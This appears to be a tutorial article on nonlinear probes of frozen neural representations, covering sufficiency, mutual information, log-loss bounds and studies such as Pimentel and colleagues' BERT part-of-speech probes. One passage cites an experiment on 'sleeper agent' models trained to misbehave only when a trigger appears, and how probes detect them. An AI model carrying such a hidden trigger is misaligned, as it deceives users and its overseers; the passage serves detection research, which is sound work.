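# Nonlinear probes as a test of whether a representation keeps the information a task needs

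## Frozen representations, probes and the question they answer

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger model, such as a language model or an image classifier, after that model's own training has finished. The probe predicts a label from the vector alone, for instance whether the main verb of a sentence is in the past tense, and its score on fresh examples is evidence of what the vector holds. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. Researchers use it to judge whether a vector still holds everything in the input that bears on the label, a property known as sufficiency.

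The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a neural network as a chain of functions, called layers, each of which takes a vector, or list of numbers, and returns another. For an input X, the vector that a chosen layer returns is the model's representation of X at that layer, written Z. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) examines an image classifier in which Z is a list of 192 numbers for each picture. Researchers need probes because nothing in the list shows what any of the numbers stands for.

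Freezing the model means keeping its weights (the numbers adjusted during its training) fixed while the probe trains. Neural networks train by sending the error backwards through the layers and correcting each weight slightly. If the probe's errors reached the model, the model would change to suit the probe, and the score would describe the altered model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, therefore stopped the probe's errors from passing back into the model. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network without disturbing it.

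### The procedure

The first step is to run a set of inputs through the frozen model and store the representation Z of each. Some layers are too large for this to be practical. The early layers of the image model Inception v3 hold a few million numbers per picture, so a single probe would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore kept only a fixed random subset of those numbers. Taking a subset can discard information, and the probe's score then applies only to the subset.

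Next, each stored vector needs a label Y. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten labelling tasks for sentences, including tense, sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. An automatic parser supplied the tense labels. When one of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand, about 85% were right. Several probes nevertheless agreed with the parser on about 90% of sentences. A probe is trained to predict the dataset's labels, including the wrong ones.

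The labelled vectors are then split into separate sets for training the probe, choosing its settings and scoring it. Conneau and colleagues used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 for each of the other two. For tense, they also kept each target verb form to a single set, so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing particular verbs. Training adjusts the probe's own weights until its predictions on the training set fit the labels well, and the score comes from the last set, which the probe was not trained on. On tense, a probe got 90.5% right using vectors from one encoder trained to translate English into German, while always guessing the same tense would get 50%.

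In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), probing performance depends on the probe, the model and the data used to train each. Changing any one of these may change the score, even if the others stay the same. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk likewise stress that a score reflects both the representation and the predictor fitted to it.

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of Z by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and turns the total into a probability. A nonlinear probe can also capture curved relationships and let the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another. It is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has one or more hidden layers between Z and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero.

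Both kinds of probe have been used for about a decade. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Köhn, and also Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for single words). The following year, Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to the intermediate layers of image models. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues used MLP probes on sentence vectors, with large training sets so that the probes could pick up any properties that were encoded nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends probes for auditing models for sensitive information, detecting trouble early, and generating hypotheses that other methods can test. Its main example is a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears.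 Simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a ranking score above 99%, where chance is 50%.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Accuracy scores a correct prediction the same whether the probe gave it high or low probability. The theory of probing mostly uses three quantities from information theory instead, measured in bits when the logarithms have base 2.

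The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before any other information is observed. It is the average of −log₂ p(y) over the labels y, where p(y) is how often y occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Log loss, or cross-entropy, measures how badly a predictor does. For each example it is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label, and the score is the average over all examples. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is 0.32 bits if the predictor gave the true label a probability of 0.8, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01.

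Mutual information measures how far knowing one variable lowers the uncertainty about another:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Here H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and Z is a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. Then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|Z) is 0.47 bits, and Z holds 0.53 bits of information about Y. The definition doesn't depend on a predictor, so it counts all the information Z holds about Y, however much computation it would take to extract.

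### Two bits and an exclusive-or

A small example, which can be worked by hand, shows how far a probe's loss can be from the mutual information. Let Z be two independent fair random bits, Z₁ and Z₂, and let Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Both bits together determine Y, so H(Y|Z) is zero and I(Z;Y) is 1 bit, the full entropy of Y. Either bit alone gives no information about Y, because Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 once that bit is known.

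The table compares three probes. The first is a linear probe with all weights set to zero. The second is a linear probe with the score 2(Z₁ + Z₂) − 1, and it outputs 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. The third is an MLP with two hidden units.

| Z₁, Z₂ | Y | Linear, zero weights | Linear, "at least one" | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
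| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.993 |
| Log loss | | 1 bit | 1.44 bits | 0.01 bits |

*Probability that each probe gives to the true label.*

No linear probe has a lower log loss than the first one. When all weights are zero, slightly raising the weight on Z₁ increases the probability of "1" in the two cases where Z₁ is 1. Y is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so the gain and the loss cancel. The same is true of the weight on Z₂. Raising the constant increases the probability of "1" in all four cases, which improves the prediction in two and worsens it equally in the other two. The loss is therefore flat at this point. As Alain and Bengio note, the log loss of a linear probe is convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, so a flat point is a minimum. The best linear log loss is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a predictor that doesn't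 use Z.

The second probe gets three cases out of four right but still does worse on log loss, because it makes a confident mistake on the fourth, where its loss is 4.4 bits. No linear rule can get all four right. A linear rule gives each case the score w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + b. The scores of the two cases with matching bits add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two cases with differing bits. A perfect rule would need one total to be negative and the other positive, but the totals are equal.

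The MLP needs only two hidden units to tell whether the bits differ. One computes Z₁ − Z₂, the other computes Z₂ − Z₁, and both replace negative values with zero. Their sum is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. With an output weight of 10 on each unit and a constant of −5, the log loss is about 0.01 bits, and larger weights can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. *Feedforward Neural Networks* uses the same output weights for a related function, "if x then y else z", on which linear prediction also fails. When the network there learned its own weights from data, it reached a worst-case error of 1%, but those weights looked nothing like the hand-made ones. A successful MLP probe therefore shows that the label is recoverable, but its weights may give little idea of how.

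Z contained all the information needed to predict Y. The linear probe tested whether some weighted sum of Z's coordinates predicts Y, and none does. The MLP tested whether a small network can recover Y from Z, and it can. If the model had one more layer that appended the absolute difference between the bits as a third coordinate, the best linear log loss would drop from 1 bit to almost zero, even though the new coordinate adds no information.

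Something like this happens in real networks. A layer cannot hold more information about the label than the layer that feeds it, yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw picture to 31% after the last block. In a small digit-recognition network, the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random, untrained weights. They illustrate the point with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of the underlying computer code. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the picture.

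The toy example exaggerates the limits of linear probes, which can sometimes recover a nonlinear label. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and some of these may already encode combinations of simpler features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of two features are common in trained models. In the small network the paper analyses, a linear readout can also recover the XOR, though it needs much larger weights than a readout of either feature alone.

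*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes did poorly at recovering the board state from the vectors of Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and that two-layer MLPs did much better. On a copy of the network with random weights, the MLPs still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, hardly an improvement on linear probes, so the gain on the trained network probably did not come from the probe alone. Later work traced the linear probes' poor results to the choice of labels. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, linear probes on the same vectors reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The two labellings differ by an exclusive-or: a piece is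 white if it is "mine" and White is to move, or if it is "yours" and Black is to move.

### Three questions

Probing studies have often conflated three questions that can have different answers for the same vector. One is whether Z contains the information at all. Mutual information measures this, and it depends on Z and Y but not on the probe.

Whether the information is easy to read is a separate question, and the answer depends on the probe family, the set of functions that the probe may be. The two bits are easy to read with a small MLP but not with a linear probe. Information can also be hard to read with an MLP. One of the encoders Conneau and colleagues studied was an autoencoder, which learns to encode a sentence as a vector from which a decoder can reconstruct the sentence. Such a vector presumably keeps most of the words. Yet when an MLP probe had to pick which of 1,000 words a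 sentence contained, its accuracy was 17.5% on the autoencoder's vectors and 88.8% on those of the same network before any training. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder's vectors contained the words in a form too complex for their MLP.

A probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds. Researchers train the probe after the model has finished training, on a task they choose, and Belinkov points out that the model's own task is no longer involved by then. Barez and colleagues warn that a vector may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

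A model can also use information that is hard to read from its internal vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tries to read task answers from these vectors in 72 pairings of a model with a task. The model's own output layer was enough to read the answer in 61 pairings. A simple correction to that layer helped in one more, and only an MLP probe succeeded in another five. No decoder worked in the last five, although adding a suitable vector to the model's internal state still steered it to the right answer in 46% to 90% of trials. The added vector may act as an instruction, with later layers computing the answer, or the answer may already have been present in a form that even the MLP could not read.

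Much of the disagreement about which probe to use arises because people are asking different questions. Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes wherever possible, which makes sense if the question is how accessible a property is. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains. Their view is the more natural starting point for a test of sufficiency, because a probe restricted to weighted sums can miss information that Z has kept.

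## What it means for a representation to be sufficient

However flexible a probe is, it cannot find more about the label in Z than the input held. The model computes Z from X alone, and this sets a ceiling:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is the data processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves in two steps in *Information and Coding Theory*. Z is computed from X, so adding Z to X leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged: H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,Z). Removing X cannot lower that uncertainty, so H(Y|X,Z) ≤ H(Y|Z). Subtracting both ends from H(Y) gives I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y). The inequality also holds if a layer adds random noise, provided the noise is unrelated to the label.

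Achille and Soatto (2017) point out in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that skip connections complicate comparisons between layers. In a ResNet, these connections carry a block's input around some of the layers inside it, so a layer may receive information that the layer just before it has lost. The data processing inequality still holds from one whole block to the next, and between the input X and any layer.

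### The information deficit

Z is sufficient for Y when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). If Z falls short, the difference is the information deficit. The two steps of the proof also give another way to write it:

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(X;Y|Z)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much X would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of X given Z. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition as its definition of sufficiency. Someone who had a sufficient vector would have no reason to change their probabilities for the label after also seeing the original picture or sentence.

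In the exclusive-or example, the deficit is zero if Z has both bits, and the full 1 bit if Z has only one.

A representation can be sufficient without allowing good predictions. Suppose again that the task is to predict a fair coin, and that X is the copy that is wrong one time in ten. If Z is identical to X, the deficit is zero, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin remain because X lacks that information. A log loss of 0.47 bits is the best achievable on that task, but on the exclusive-or task it would mean the probe had failed to recover almost half the information. A probe's loss therefore has to be compared with the best loss achievable from X, which usually must be estimated.

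The deficit also measures how far the label probabilities shift when Z replaces X. Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, show that it equals the average divergence between the label probabilities given X and those given Z, where divergence is the extra log loss from forecasting with the second set of probabilities when the first is correct. They call Z an ε-approximate sufficient statistic if the deficit is at most ε, which is more useful for real networks than an exact equality. They apply this to image encoders that learn by matching two altered copies of the same picture, with the second copy as Y. They bound the error on later tasks by a constant times the square root of the deficit, plus a term for the alterations' effect on the task. Halving the deficit's part of the bound therefore requires reducing the deficit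 to a quarter.

### Fisher's sufficient statistic

The word "sufficient" comes from statistics. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wanted to replace a mass of data with a few numbers that contained all the relevant information. He called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample gave any additional information about the unknown parameter being estimated.

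Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate p, its unknown probability of heads. Any particular sequence with k heads has probability pᵏ(1−p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, whatever order the heads came in. The number of heads is therefore sufficient for p, meaning that once it is known, the order gives no further information about p.

In probing, the joint distribution of X and Y is fixed, and the unknown is the label of a single input rather than a parameter. The same mathematics applies if we treat p as random, with p playing the role of Y and the sequence of tosses playing the role of X. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) traces the version of sufficiency for labels to work by Li in 1991, which looked for linear summaries of the inputs to a regression.

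Fisher also noticed that which information in a sample is relevant depends on what the statistician wants to estimate. For example, they might need both the mean and the standard deviation of a population, or only the standard deviation. Similarly, when the task is to predict labels, what a representation has to keep depends on the loss.

### Relevant for which loss?

Suppose the label Y is 1 with probability 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. The best guess is 1 for both, so a representation can treat the two inputs as the same if the goal is to guess the label correctly as often as possible. It has to keep them apart if the goal is to forecast the probability that Y is 1.

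Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, defines sufficiency for a fixed distribution of X and Y and a fixed loss, which scores each possible decision against the true label. A best decision for an input is one with the lowest expected loss given that input. Z is "Bayes-sufficient" for the loss if some head, a function of Z alone, makes a best decision with probability 1. The head can be any function, however hard to compute, whereas a probe has to come from a limited family.

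| Loss | Best decision | What Z must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (accuracy) | Most likely class | Most likely class |
| Squared error | Mean of Y given X | That mean |
| Log loss | Probability of every class given X | All of those probabilities |

Each row follows from a short calculation. Under zero-one loss, guessing class a has an expected loss of 1 − P(Y=a|X), which is lowest for the most likely class. Under squared error, the expected loss of a guess is its squared distance from the conditional mean, plus a variance that does not depend on the guess. Under log loss, the expected loss of a forecast is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the divergence between them and the forecast, which is zero only if the two are identical.

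For a label that is 0 or 1, the conditional mean is P(Y=1|X), so a representation that is sufficient for squared error is also sufficient for log loss, and vice versa. When the label can take more than two values, a representation that is sufficient for squared error may not be sufficient for log loss. Suppose Y is always 1 for one input, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability for another. Y has a mean of 1 for both inputs, so a representation that merges them is sufficient for squared error but not for log loss.

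Ties weaken the requirement. If classes a and b are tied as the most likely for one input, and a alone is the most likely for another, a representation can merge the two inputs without reducing accuracy, since a is a best guess for both.

A representation that is sufficient for log loss is sufficient for every other loss, because the full class probabilities determine the best decision under any of them. Log loss also matches the information-theoretic definition. The lowest log loss achievable from Z is H(Y|Z), and the lowest from X is H(Y|X), so the gap between them is the information deficit.

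Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give another argument for log loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They measure how relevant Z is to Y, under any loss function, by how much the best achievable loss drops once Z is available. They then require that this relevance not increase when a change of labels discards only distinctions in Y that are unrelated to Z.

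Accuracy can violate this condition. Suppose the labels are tabby cat, black cat and dog. Half the time, Z gives them probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and the other half 20%, 20% and 60%. "Dog" is always the best guess, so accuracy is 50% with or without Z. The two kinds of cat are equally common whatever Z is, so merging them discards nothing related to Z. Once they are merged, the best guess is "cat" in half the cases and "dog" in the other half, and Z raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. The mutual information between Z and the label is 0.03 bits both before and after the merger.

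Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, mutual information is, up to a constant factor, the only measure of this kind that meets the condition. With two classes, other measures meet it too, including the gain in accuracy. But even with two classes, accuracy can stay the same when information is lost.

### A sign and five levels

Sevetlidis demonstrates this with an example small enough to calculate exactly. S is a sign, +1 or −1, and T is a level from 1 to 5. Both are uniformly random and independent of each other. As T increases, the probability that Y is 1 rises in steps of 0.1 from 0.55 to 0.95 when S is +1, and falls in steps of 0.1 from 0.45 to 0.05 when S is −1. A third variable, U, has seven possible values and is unrelated to Y.

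The best guess is 1 when S is +1 and 0 when S is −1, whatever T is. This guess is right 75% of the time, the average of the five levels, so S alone is sufficient for accuracy.

S is not sufficient for log loss, because the best forecast from S alone is 0.75 for every positive case, which is correct only at the middle level.

| T (with S = +1) | True P(Y=1) | Forecast from S alone | Extra log loss (bits) |
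|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.208 |

The average of the last column is 0.084 bits, and by symmetry it is the same when S is −1. This is the average divergence in Lin and Mei's result, so it is also S's information deficit. Sevetlidis reports the losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The best log loss is 0.5623 nats using S alone and 0.5038 nats using both S and T.

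| Z | Best accuracy | Best log loss (nats) | I(Z;Y) (bits) | Deficit (bits) | I(X;Z) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 75% | 0.5623 | 0.189 | 0.084 | 1.00 |
| (S,T) | 75% | 0.5038 | 0.273 | 0 | 3.32 |
| (S,T,U) | 75% | 0.5038 | 0.273 | 0 | 6.13 |

S has lost nearly a third of the information about the label, but its best accuracy is exactly the same as that of the full input. A researcher who compared only accuracies would conclude that nothing was missing. When Sevetlidis trained heads on 10,000 examples instead of calculating the optimum, accuracy was again the same with S as with (S,T), but log loss was about 0.059 nats higher with S (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.061).

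The information missing from S doesn't matter if a later system needs only the more likely label, but S is not sufficient if that system has to treat a 55% chance differently from a 95% chance.

### Sufficient and minimal

The representation (S,T,U) keeps all the information the task needs, but it is larger than necessary. Sufficiency doesn't limit how much extra information a representation can keep. The whole input is sufficient for any label, but *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that such a representation copies the data without extracting anything from it.

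A minimal representation is a sufficient one that keeps no surplus information. Achille and Soatto define it as the sufficient representation with the smallest I(X;Z), and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* defines it as one that can be computed from every other sufficient representation. In the example, (S,T) is minimal for log loss because all ten combinations of S and T have different label probabilities, and merging any two would lose information about the label. For accuracy, S is minimal, and (S,T) contains surplus information.

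Federici and colleagues split the information that Z holds about the input into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

They call I(Z;Y) predictive and I(X;Z|Y) superfluous. The name "superfluous" can mislead when the label is uncertain. For (S,T), the predictive part is 0.27 bits and the "superfluous" part is 3.05 bits, but none of those 3.05 bits can be removed without losing sufficiency. Specifying which of the ten probabilities applies takes 3.32 bits, and even knowing the right probability helps little in predicting the outcome of a single case. For (S,T,U), the superfluous part is 5.86 bits, of which only the 2.81 bits about U can be removed.

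A minimal representation is useful partly because it limits how much information Z can contain about nuisances, variables such as U that affect the input but are independent of the label. Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient Z contains at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) of information about any nuisance, provided the nuisance affects Z only through X. Reducing I(X;Z) while keeping Z sufficient therefore lowers this bound for every such nuisance.

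Good predictions cannot show that a representation is minimal. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves this by adding to any representation a coordinate that the head does not use. Every prediction and every loss stays the same, whatever the new coordinate holds. In one demonstration, the extra coordinates recorded the visual style of each picture in the OfficeHome image collection. The accuracy of probes for style rose from 66.7% to 100%, and the model's classifications did not change.

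That surplus was deliberate, but ordinary training can also produce models with similar accuracy and quite different representations. Sevetlidis trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a nuisance variable. The standard model classified the type of bird with 87.7% accuracy, and a model with a narrow bottleneck reached 88.3%. Probes recovered the background with 88.7% accuracy from the standard model's vectors and 82.1% from the bottleneck model's. The bottleneck model's vectors varied along about 2 effective directions, compared with about 36 for the standard model's.

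### What trained encoders keep

The study of Bayes-sufficient representations also tests whether networks keep only what their training objective requires. Sevetlidis trained encoders on noisy, continuous inputs in which S was easy to detect and T was harder. Some encoders learned to predict only the more likely label, for which S is enough. Others learned to predict the label probability, which also depends on T. Each type had a narrow and a wide version, and a wide encoder with random weights served as a control. Sevetlidis then froze the encoders and trained probes to recover S, T and the pair (S,T). The results are averages over 30 runs.

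| Encoder | S | T | (S,T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Classification, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Random weights, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |

*Probe accuracy. Chance is 0.5 for S, 0.2 for T and 0.1 for the pair.*

The narrow classifier kept S and left T at chance, so its representation was close to minimal for its task. The wide classifier kept some of T, although its objective did not require this. The random encoder scored 0.347 on T, so the wide classifier probably retained T from the input without learning to extract it. Training on probabilities made the pair much easier to recover at either width.

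The scores for T can understate how much information about T a representation keeps. Identifying the right pair also identifies the right T. In the narrow probability encoder, the pair probe was right 47.7% of the time, so T can be recovered at least that often, but the probe trained directly on T was right only 27.6% of the time. This may be because the encoder arranges the cases by their probability. Level 5 would then sit at both ends of the scale, at 0.05 and 0.95, and a simple probe would have trouble treating it as a single class. The input noise also limits how well any method could recover T, so a score below 100% does not by itself show that an encoder lost information.

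A final experiment used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, with 277 species grouped into 106 genera and 40 families. Each species belongs to only one family, so a representation that is sufficient for species is also sufficient for family. Sevetlidis trained encoders to recognize one level of this hierarchy and then probed them for the others.

Encoders trained on families kept a good deal of information about species. Probes recovered the species from the wide version (512 numbers per picture) with 42.9% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for a wide encoder trained on species. With a narrow family encoder (64 numbers), species accuracy was 31.5%, while family accuracy was slightly higher than with the wide one, at 82.3% against 78.9%. When probes were given the true family and only had to choose among its species, they reached 49.8% accuracy with the wide family encoder and 36.6% with the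 narrow one.

All the iNaturalist probes were linear, so the narrow encoder may have kept information about species that only a nonlinear probe could recover.

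## From a probe's loss to a bound on information

Sufficiency depends on H(Y|Z), which researchers cannot measure directly because they don't know the true label probabilities for each vector. They can measure a probe's log loss, which exceeds H(Y|Z) by an average of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence introduced above.

Consider all the examples that share one value z of the representation. Let p(y) be the true probability of label y for these examples, and q(y) the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's expected loss is the average of −log₂ q(y), with each label weighted by its true probability. It splits into two sums:

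−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the label given z. The second is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Averaging over all values of z gives:

expected log loss = H(Y|Z) + average KL divergence

The KL divergence cannot be negative, so the expected loss is never below H(Y|Z). Subtracting it from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information:

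I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − expected log loss

Suppose again that Y is a fair coin flip and Z is a copy that is wrong one time in ten, so Z holds 0.53 bits of information about Y. The table shows three probes that all predict that Y equals Z, but with different confidence.

| Probability given to "Y equals Z" | Log loss | KL divergence | Lower bound on I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
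| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

*Losses, divergences and bounds in bits.*

All three bounds are correct, but only the probe with the right probabilities gives a bound equal to the true value. The bound from a very poor probe can be negative. The second linear probe in the exclusive-or example had a loss of 1.44 bits on a label with 1 bit of entropy, so its lower bound on the information in Z is −0.44 bits, which any vector satisfies.

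The bound applies to the expected loss over all possible examples, but researchers measure an average over a test set. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives a standard confidence interval for the gap between the two. If the probe never gives a label a probability below about 0.001, no loss exceeds 10 bits. With 10,000 independent test examples, the expected loss is then within 0.14 bits of the measured average with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the gap is usually much smaller because most losses are far below 10 bits.

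H(Y) also has to be estimated, which is easy for a label with few values but hard if Y is a whole sentence or picture. McAllester and Stratos prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a reliable lower bound on mutual information above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N examples. For 10,000 examples the limit is about 34 bits. A label with 16 values has an entropy of at most 4 bits, so the limit doesn't affect ordinary probing.

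### The argument for the best probe

For a given representation and task, H(Y) and H(Y|Z) are fixed, so the choice of probe affects only the KL term. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) concludes that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound.

Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a complex one might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues replied that this distinction disappears if the aim is to measure mutual information, because a probe can learn to predict the label from Z only if Z contains information about the label.

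Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction. A low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe with a small KL divergence, and the loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters most when comparing representations. Suppose one representation leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty and its probe has a divergence of 0.3 bits, while another leaves 0.4 bits and its probe has a divergence of 0.05 bits. The losses are 0.5 and 0.45 bits, so the representation with less information looks better. The lower bound on information still holds for both, since the expected loss cannot fall below H(Y|Z), however small the divergence.

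*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) objects that if a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may be due to the probe's own power. On fresh examples, even the most powerful probe cannot extract information that Z lacks. But it may do a lot of computation to reach a label that the model never worked out, so the objection is a good one if the question is how accessible the label is. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that ease of extraction was a separate matter and urged others to define it more rigorously.

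### Why the deficit is harder to measure

To test sufficiency, researchers also have to estimate the best loss achievable from X. They train a reference model to predict Y directly from X, and subtract its loss from the probe's. The reference model's loss has the same form as the probe's: H(Y|X) plus a KL divergence of its own. Subtracting one from the other gives:

measured deficit = true deficit + probe's KL − reference model's KL

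A weak probe increases the measured deficit, while a weak reference model reduces it. Both KL terms are unknown because calculating them would require the true label probabilities. The measured deficit is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one.

| True deficit | Probe's KL | Reference model's KL | Measured deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
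| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

*Invented figures, in bits.*

The first two rows give the same result, although Z is sufficient in one and not in the other. In the second row the two errors happen to cancel. If the reference model has a large error, improving only the probe can bring the measured deficit down to zero while Z is still missing information.

McAllester and Stratos make the same point about any difference between two estimated entropies, and their experiments show errors in both directions. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 18.41 nats, two versions of their estimator gave 18.38 and 18.42. On real text, they used one language model to predict a sentence by itself and another to predict it from its translation. The estimate was 55 bits for matched pairs and −2.64 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value should be about zero.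 The difference can therefore be a good estimate even though it isn't a bound. But on the artificial data, they had tuned their models to come as close as possible to the known answer, which isn't possible in ordinary use.

The true deficit is at most the probe's expected loss, because the deficit is H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), and H(Y|X) is never negative. An expected loss of 0.02 bits therefore shows that Z is close to sufficient, without any reference model. The bound is of little use when the label is uncertain even given the whole input, as in the coin example.

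Second, a negative measured deficit comes from error in the reference model. The true deficit cannot be negative, so the reference model's KL must be at least as large as the measured deficit's shortfall below zero. The frozen model and the probe together are then a better reference model, because they also predict Y from X and have a lower loss.

### Parts of speech in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues' main experiment shows how large these errors can be. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. The task was to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its vector. A word's part of speech can depend on context, as with "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music".

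They wanted to know how much information BERT's vectors add beyond the identity of the word. To measure this, they introduced control functions, which deliberately discard some of a representation's information. They preferred these to control tasks, which randomize the labels. Their control functions removed the context by replacing each BERT vector with a fixed vector for the same word. One used fastText, which learns word vectors from large amounts of text and takes spelling into account. The other used one-hot vectors, which give each word a separate entry with no built-in similarity to any other word.

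The gain is the BERT vector's information about the label minus the control vector's. This is an information deficit with the BERT vector as X and the control vector as Z. By the data processing inequality, it cannot be negative.

The probes were MLPs in which each hidden layer was half the size of the one before. For every estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, including the number and size of the layers and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training to reduce overfitting). They kept the probe with the lowest loss on a validation set and reported its loss on a separate test set. They did this for eleven languages, six of which appear in the table.

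| Language | Training words | H(Y) | Loss, BERT | Loss, fastText | Loss, one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
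| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |

*Entropies, losses and gains in bits. Some gains differ from the difference between the losses because of rounding.*

In English, the part-of-speech label has 3.61 bits of entropy and the BERT probe's loss is 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. The fastText vectors hold at least 3.22 bits. BERT's estimated gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the label's entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that most words are not very ambiguous, and that a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech.

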